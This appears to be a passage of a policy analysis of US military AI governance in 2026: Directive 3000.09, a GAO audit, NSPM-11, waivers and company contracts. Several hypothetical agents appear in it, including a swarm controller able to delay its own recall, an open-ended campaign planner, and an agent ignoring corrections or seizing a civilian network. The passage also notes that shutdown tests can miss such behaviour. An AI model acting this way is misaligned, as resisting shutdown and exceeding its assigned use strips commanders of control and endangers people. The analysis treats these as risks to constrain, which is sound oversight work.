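Because the clause uses the words "be able to", engineers can comply by removing the actions that would let a system delay its shutdown. A rule that required a perfect scoring function might be impossible to obey, since Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues found none that met all their conditions for accepting shutdown.

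The radar hunter complies easily. Its approval can list everything it does, and its software cannot affect its own radio or obtain anything new. The swarm controller fails because it can place its relay drones where a recall will arrive late. If people fixed the relays' positions, assigned the drones and listed the permitted kinds of attack, it might comply, even though it would still destroy as much as it could. Officials would then at least have a written description of its methods when judging it.

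The campaign planner fails because it can use any means that officers will agree to order, and because "win" sets no level at which it should stop looking for improvements. Commanders could give it a smaller job, such as producing three plans by 18:00 for moving a brigade across a river, each with an estimated 90 per cent chance of success within two days. They would have it stop once it had delivered the plans.

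This sentence also has weaknesses. An approval could list "any lawful action" as a means, so the rule would have to require approvals to name kinds of action specific enough for testers to try one by one. Officials can read the instructions that commanders give a language model, but nobody can directly read what its training has led it to pursue. The last part of the rule would therefore depend on tests that give the agent chances to delay its shutdown, and these tests can miss such behaviour in capable models.

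### What it would cost

A plain ban on open-ended objectives would have ruled out useful systems. A search drone looks for as many earthquake survivors as it can find, and a commander would have no good reason to stop it at 50. A route planner looks for the fastest road available. The drafted sentence permits both because each does only a few things, which its approval can list.

The rule would be a greater burden on agents that defend computer networks. Intruders keep inventing new methods, so defenders want software that improvises day and night. Defenders would have to list the software's countermeasures or give it finite tasks, such as removing every known intruder within an eight-hour shift. An officer would then have to renew the task three times a day. That takes little effort in a quiet week, but defenders could lose the network if a renewal came late during an attack.

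Planning staffs would get somewhat worse plans. A planning agent that stops at an estimated 90 per cent chance of success may miss a plan that would have reached 95 and saved lives. Weapons out of radio contact would also be less adaptable, because an enemy who learned which methods were on the list could prepare for them. CSIS warns that Russia, which fields highly autonomous drones in Ukraine, is learning from every engagement there, and that American caution has disadvantages.

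The rule would still allow much of what CSIS hopes for. CSIS wants drones that can take a goal and work out how to achieve it, including how to choose a route, navigate without GPS and strike. A drone ordered to destroy one bridge before dawn could have all of that freedom, as long as it could not delay its own recall or take another unit's munitions.

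## Are the limits followed, and can they be waived or rewritten?

To refuse the swarm controller, an official would need staff who can examine it and written requirements to judge it against. The best public evidence on whether the Pentagon has either is a review of its responsible-AI work that GAO, Congress's audit office, published on 14 October 2026.

### What the auditors found

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Its questions were about six "tenets" from a May 2021 memorandum in which the deputy secretary of defense explained how to put the AI Ethical Principles into practice. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

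Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states the first result more strongly, reporting that the four officials said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

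Requirements specify what a contractor has to deliver and what testers have to check. If they don't include a well-defined use, the contractor has no duty to deliver a system that stays within one.

The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. The survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of the 378 AI use cases the Pentagon reported in February 2026, and GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The survey does show that at least four teams had started work on military AI without aligning their requirements with the department's guidance, and that nobody had stopped them.

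The result is less alarming than it sounds. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add the missing requirements. The tenets are also not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR. However, the officials were describing their own projects to auditors and had some reason to make them look good.

The survey provides even less evidence about compliance with Directive 3000.09, because some of the ten projects were not weapons and a team could ignore a tenet without breaching the directive. There seems to be no comparable public audit of the directive.

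GAO's department-wide findings do not depend on the sample. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 tasks, many meant to produce the tools and procedures project teams would need. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By February, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, or one for every 126 use cases. However, the division mainly issues guidance and leaves the services to apply it.

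A working council was supposed to help the services apply the guidance consistently, but it stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions uneven readings of the guidance as one problem that could go unresolved if the council lapsed again. Uneven readings are a serious problem for a phrase like "explicit, well-defined uses", because its effect depends heavily on how strictly each reader interprets it.

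The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. But its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the chief AI office was being reorganized. The head of that office had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering.

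The same under secretary oversees developmental testing and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. This arrangement may help the offices work together, but it also means the official responsible for speeding up military AI supervises much of the checking.

### What is known about the senior reviews

No weapon is publicly known to have passed the senior review. The Pentagon has not published a list of the weapons the services have submitted or said how many its officials approved or refused.

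The approvals may be classified, or the services may have submitted few weapons or none. The services can also avoid the review by using a capable weapon in a restricted way. Tan gives the example of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators flew them by hand until the final dive. Because a person selected the target, the munition was semi-autonomous.

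Some projects may test the review more directly. Tan mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. Its engineers would not need senior approval for early experiments, so the project's existence does not show that anyone has granted that approval or evaded the review.

Congress is entitled to know more than the public, because the 2025 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to report to it every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The department has a good reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which American weapons can fight without a radio link. It could still publish the number of weapons submitted, approved, refused and exempted by waiver without naming any of them. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the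 review is strict, a formality or rarely used.

### The waiver for urgent military need

Under paragraph 4.2 of the directive, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define "urgent". The waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still meet the conditions in paragraph 1.2.a, and lawyers must still examine it.

Suppose an enemy begins attacking cargo ships with explosive motorboats, and the US Navy has a prototype uncrewed vessel that can find and sink such boats by itself. The three officials might take months to approve the vessel, while a waiver could let the navy send it out within weeks. The vessel would still need limits on time and area, and tests that gave sufficient confidence in it. But no senior official outside the navy would have to verify the limits or read the test results unless the deputy secretary asked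 for them.

Some form of waiver is reasonable, because a rule that left sailors undefended during a six-month review would be abandoned in the first emergency. But the directive sets no expiry date for waivers, so the prototype could stay in service long after the attacks had stopped.

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions. An exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. On duration and reporting, these rules are stricter than the rules for fielding an autonomous weapon without review, and could serve as a model for them.

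A waiver would matter especially for an open-ended optimizing agent such as the swarm controller. The best chance of stopping it is that one of the approving officials asks what it maximizes and refuses to approve it. A waiver replaces these officials' separate judgments with that of one person, who is deciding under pressure and has already been told that the need is urgent.

### The order to rewrite the directive

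By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not announced the updated directive that NSPM-11 ordered. It may have finished the update without announcing it, although it published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The 2024 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should soon learn of any secret revision.

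Other work on autonomous weapons has continued in the meantime. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. The milestones Vincent lists include nominating a commander by 7 January and consulting Congress about powers to buy weapons, but not the overdue directive. The new command would have to follow whichever version of the directive was in force, and it would probably want many more weapons than the senior review has handled.

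The memorandum sets two aims for the update that may conflict. The new text must be consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and with a policy of ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test it rigorously. Drafters could cite the first aim to shorten the senior review, if they consider it an unnecessary barrier, or the second to extend the review to planning agents.

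The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, expects the first outcome. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while speeding up the use of AI. That criticism concerns surveillance more than weapons. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, as well as using AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias, but it contains no similar prohibition on any use of force.

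NSPM-11 has already removed one set of limits by rescinding President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that accompanied it. That guidance listed prohibited uses, including removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other American policies on nuclear weapons still call for human control, so the rescission does not permit an AI to launch a nuclear weapon. But the list lasted less than two years, which shows how quickly a limit can disappear when its only basis is an instruction from the executive branch.

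No single government can rewrite NATO's principles, because the allies adopted them together. The Political Declaration is easier to abandon, since a government can stop promoting it, as the United States seems to have done.

### What the new definitions require

The four qualities that the memorandum demands of AI come with definitions, which are likely to influence the updated directive.

| Quality | What the memorandum means by it | What it leaves open |
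|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How narrow the requirement and the conditions must be |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | Whether it should carry on or stop when it leaves those conditions |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Which objectives are acceptable |
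| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | Whether they must be able to switch it off, and how quickly |

The definition of reliability comes closest to requiring defined uses, because testing whether a system performs "as required" depends on a written requirement and written conditions. But the definition allows a requirement as broad as maximizing enemy losses and conditions as broad as a whole theatre of war.

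Robustness can conflict with limits on use. Suppose a gust of wind carries a loitering munition out of its assigned square. Under Directive 3000.09, it must break off or ask its operator for input. A contractor could claim that a munition that kept searching for targets just as well outside the square was more robust. Robustness is compatible with the limit if "performance" includes stopping at the boundary, but the updated directive would need to say so. Otherwise a programme might reward systems for working outside the use envelope, regardless of whether they should be there.

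Controllability is broader than the directive in that people must be able to monitor a system's outcomes, which need not involve force. Operators should therefore be able to see and correct an agent's takeover of a civilian telephone network, which the directive's term "unintended engagement" does not cover. But the definition is weaker than the *Governable* principle, which specifically requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. Correction "as needed" could mean just sending an agent new instructions, which it might not follow.

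None of the definitions requires anyone to know beforehand what methods a system will use.

The memorandum also does not repeat the phrase "explicit, well-defined uses". Its nearest equivalent is a requirement that agencies choose AI technologies "optimized for their intended use". This requires the technology to perform well at its intended use but does not limit it to that use. A language model could be the best available tool for planning supply convoys and still be able to do many other things. The same paragraph calls for agencies to share these technologies across "multiple missions where possible". Sharing saves money, but the first team may never have tested the technology for the new missions.

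The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles still contain the older phrase. An updated directive could keep those principles in full or replace them with the four new qualities. Replacing them would remove the clearest textual basis for asking a programme to define what its system is for.

The memorandum may also affect testing. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it orders standardized methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, or by 3 October. The White House is to review the methods before publication, and agencies may publish them only "where appropriate". If the methods set numerical thresholds for failures, or require testers to record how an agent succeeded, they could constrain military agents more than a new definition would. A classified annex, due in September,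 may contain further limits that outsiders cannot read.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The administration's preference for speed was clear before NSPM-11. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" military, set new timelines for development, and required the department to measure how much new AI capabilities affect its missions. This measure is sensible, but it rewards results. A team that recorded only which missions an agent completed would not learn how the agent completed them.

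Hegseth explained the priority in a speech at SpaceX that month, saying that in a long race over military AI, the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it, so he was accepting some of the risk that safety researchers see in open-ended objectives.

His claim is plausible for many systems. If a program that sorts maintenance reports misinterprets its task, a mechanic loses an afternoon, and delaying the program for a year to perfect it would do more harm. But if an agent has access to a theatre's munitions and networks, imperfect alignment could lead to attacks that nobody wanted. He did not distinguish between the two cases in the speech. A rule that did so would allow the first system to be approved quickly, leaving more staff time for the second.

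Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons objected to the general approach in a letter of 21 September. They wrote that agencies seemed to have put faster adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times. The vacancies in the Responsible AI Division support their complaint, but the division's troubles began before the January strategy. The council had already stopped meeting in 2024.

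### Company contracts as a limit

Companies that sell AI to the military can set their own limits through usage policies and contracts. The January strategy is meant to remove many of these limits. According to GAO, it specifies that responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over such a constraint in February because Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

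One argument for the department's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they can't remove a company's board. A general would also be right to worry about software whose supplier could refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. But the department's position makes the limits depend more on its own rules, which it can rewrite.

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in its agreement with the Pentagon, part of which it published at the end of February 2026. The agreement cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date and repeats its requirement for verification, validation and realistic testing. OpenAI said the agreement referred to existing law and policy so that later changes would not loosen the standards for its models. If that interpretation is correct, the 2023 text could still apply to the military's use of those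 models even if the Pentagon replaced it.

The agreement bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. The directive's general standard is human judgment rather than control, so the Pentagon could argue that this condition seldom applies.

Enforcing the agreement would also be difficult. A company might not know how the military was using its model on a classified network. If it found a breach, it could sue or end the contract, but NSPM-11 is meant to prevent it from unilaterally switching off the model. A company that repeatedly resisted could lose its contracts under the same memorandum.

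### Counter-drone weapons

The pressure for speed is easiest to justify for defences against small drones, which have flown over American bases in growing numbers. Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review, so much of the outside checking comes from other safety and legal reviews.

Hegseth's September 2026 counter-drone memo lets one part of the department reuse a safety review that another part has completed, if the configuration and use case are the same. For example, if the air force has reviewed a jammer for a remote desert base, the army could install the same jammer at a similar base without a new review. The army would need a new review to install the jammer beside a civilian airport or to run it with different software.

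The condition is stricter than the directive's rule on modified weapons, under which small changes do not require a new approval. It also shows that a ministry can move quickly and still limit use, because the ministry skips only work that somebody has already done. The condition would be harder to apply to an agent that changes its own methods, since an army could install an identical copy and find a few weeks later that the two behaved differently.

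The memo also puts pressure on reviewers by requiring officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of drone defence. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes this requirement, which appears in a corrected copy dated 5 November. Hegseth wrote in that copy, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions."

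Recording the harm a refusal may cause is good practice, because people tend to notice an accident that an official allowed and overlook an attack that a quicker approval would have stopped. But an official who must explain every refusal to a task force, and doesn't have to explain approvals in the same way, will probably approve more. A matching record of approvals that led to accidents would give commanders a fairer comparison.

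The corrected copy also changed the route for legal reviews. Components now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the corrected copy omits a line about coordinating fielding reviews with a particular deputy general counsel. The Pentagon did not explain the changes, which may simply reflect a reorganization.

### The administration's case that delay is a risk

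NSPM-11 argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while rivals fielded autonomous systems with little concern for human oversight. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes a similar point about rivals. NSPM-11 also argues that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If so, a review that delays a more accurate weapon by a year leaves troops using a less accurate one, which kills some people who would otherwise have lived.

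The harm from delay is real, and the three policy texts barely address it. How much weight it should get depends on the worst thing a system could do. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two lives a month, and six more months of review would reduce the chance of an accident that kills 20 people from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Twelve people would die because of the delay, and the review would save 0.8 lives on average, so the military should field the gun without the extra review. Now suppose the system is an agent that would also save two lives a month, but its worst accident could kill 10,000 people. The same reduction in risk would save 400 lives on average, far more than the 12 lost to the delay, so the military should do the review.

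The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new kind of agent so precisely, but they show why an argument that succeeds for a base's defences can fail for a campaign planner. They also suggest that reviews should get longer as a system's means and domain widen, which none of the three texts requires.

The administration's case would be stronger with an example of a useful autonomous weapon that the senior review had delayed, but none is publicly known, and the review can already be waived in emergencies. The department's secrecy also weakens the critics' case, because they cannot name a dangerous weapon that the review stopped.

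Haste can also harm military operations. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona made this argument in a letter to Hegseth a week after the president signed NSPM-11 (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). If a hastily fielded weapon killed allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts American forces, he wrote, that country might restrict the use of its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by feeding the weapon false information.

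Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He wanted to know, among other things, how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the department had told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. Two of the questions also dealt with decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover. He did not ask what the systems would be built to maximize. The Pentagon has not published a reply.
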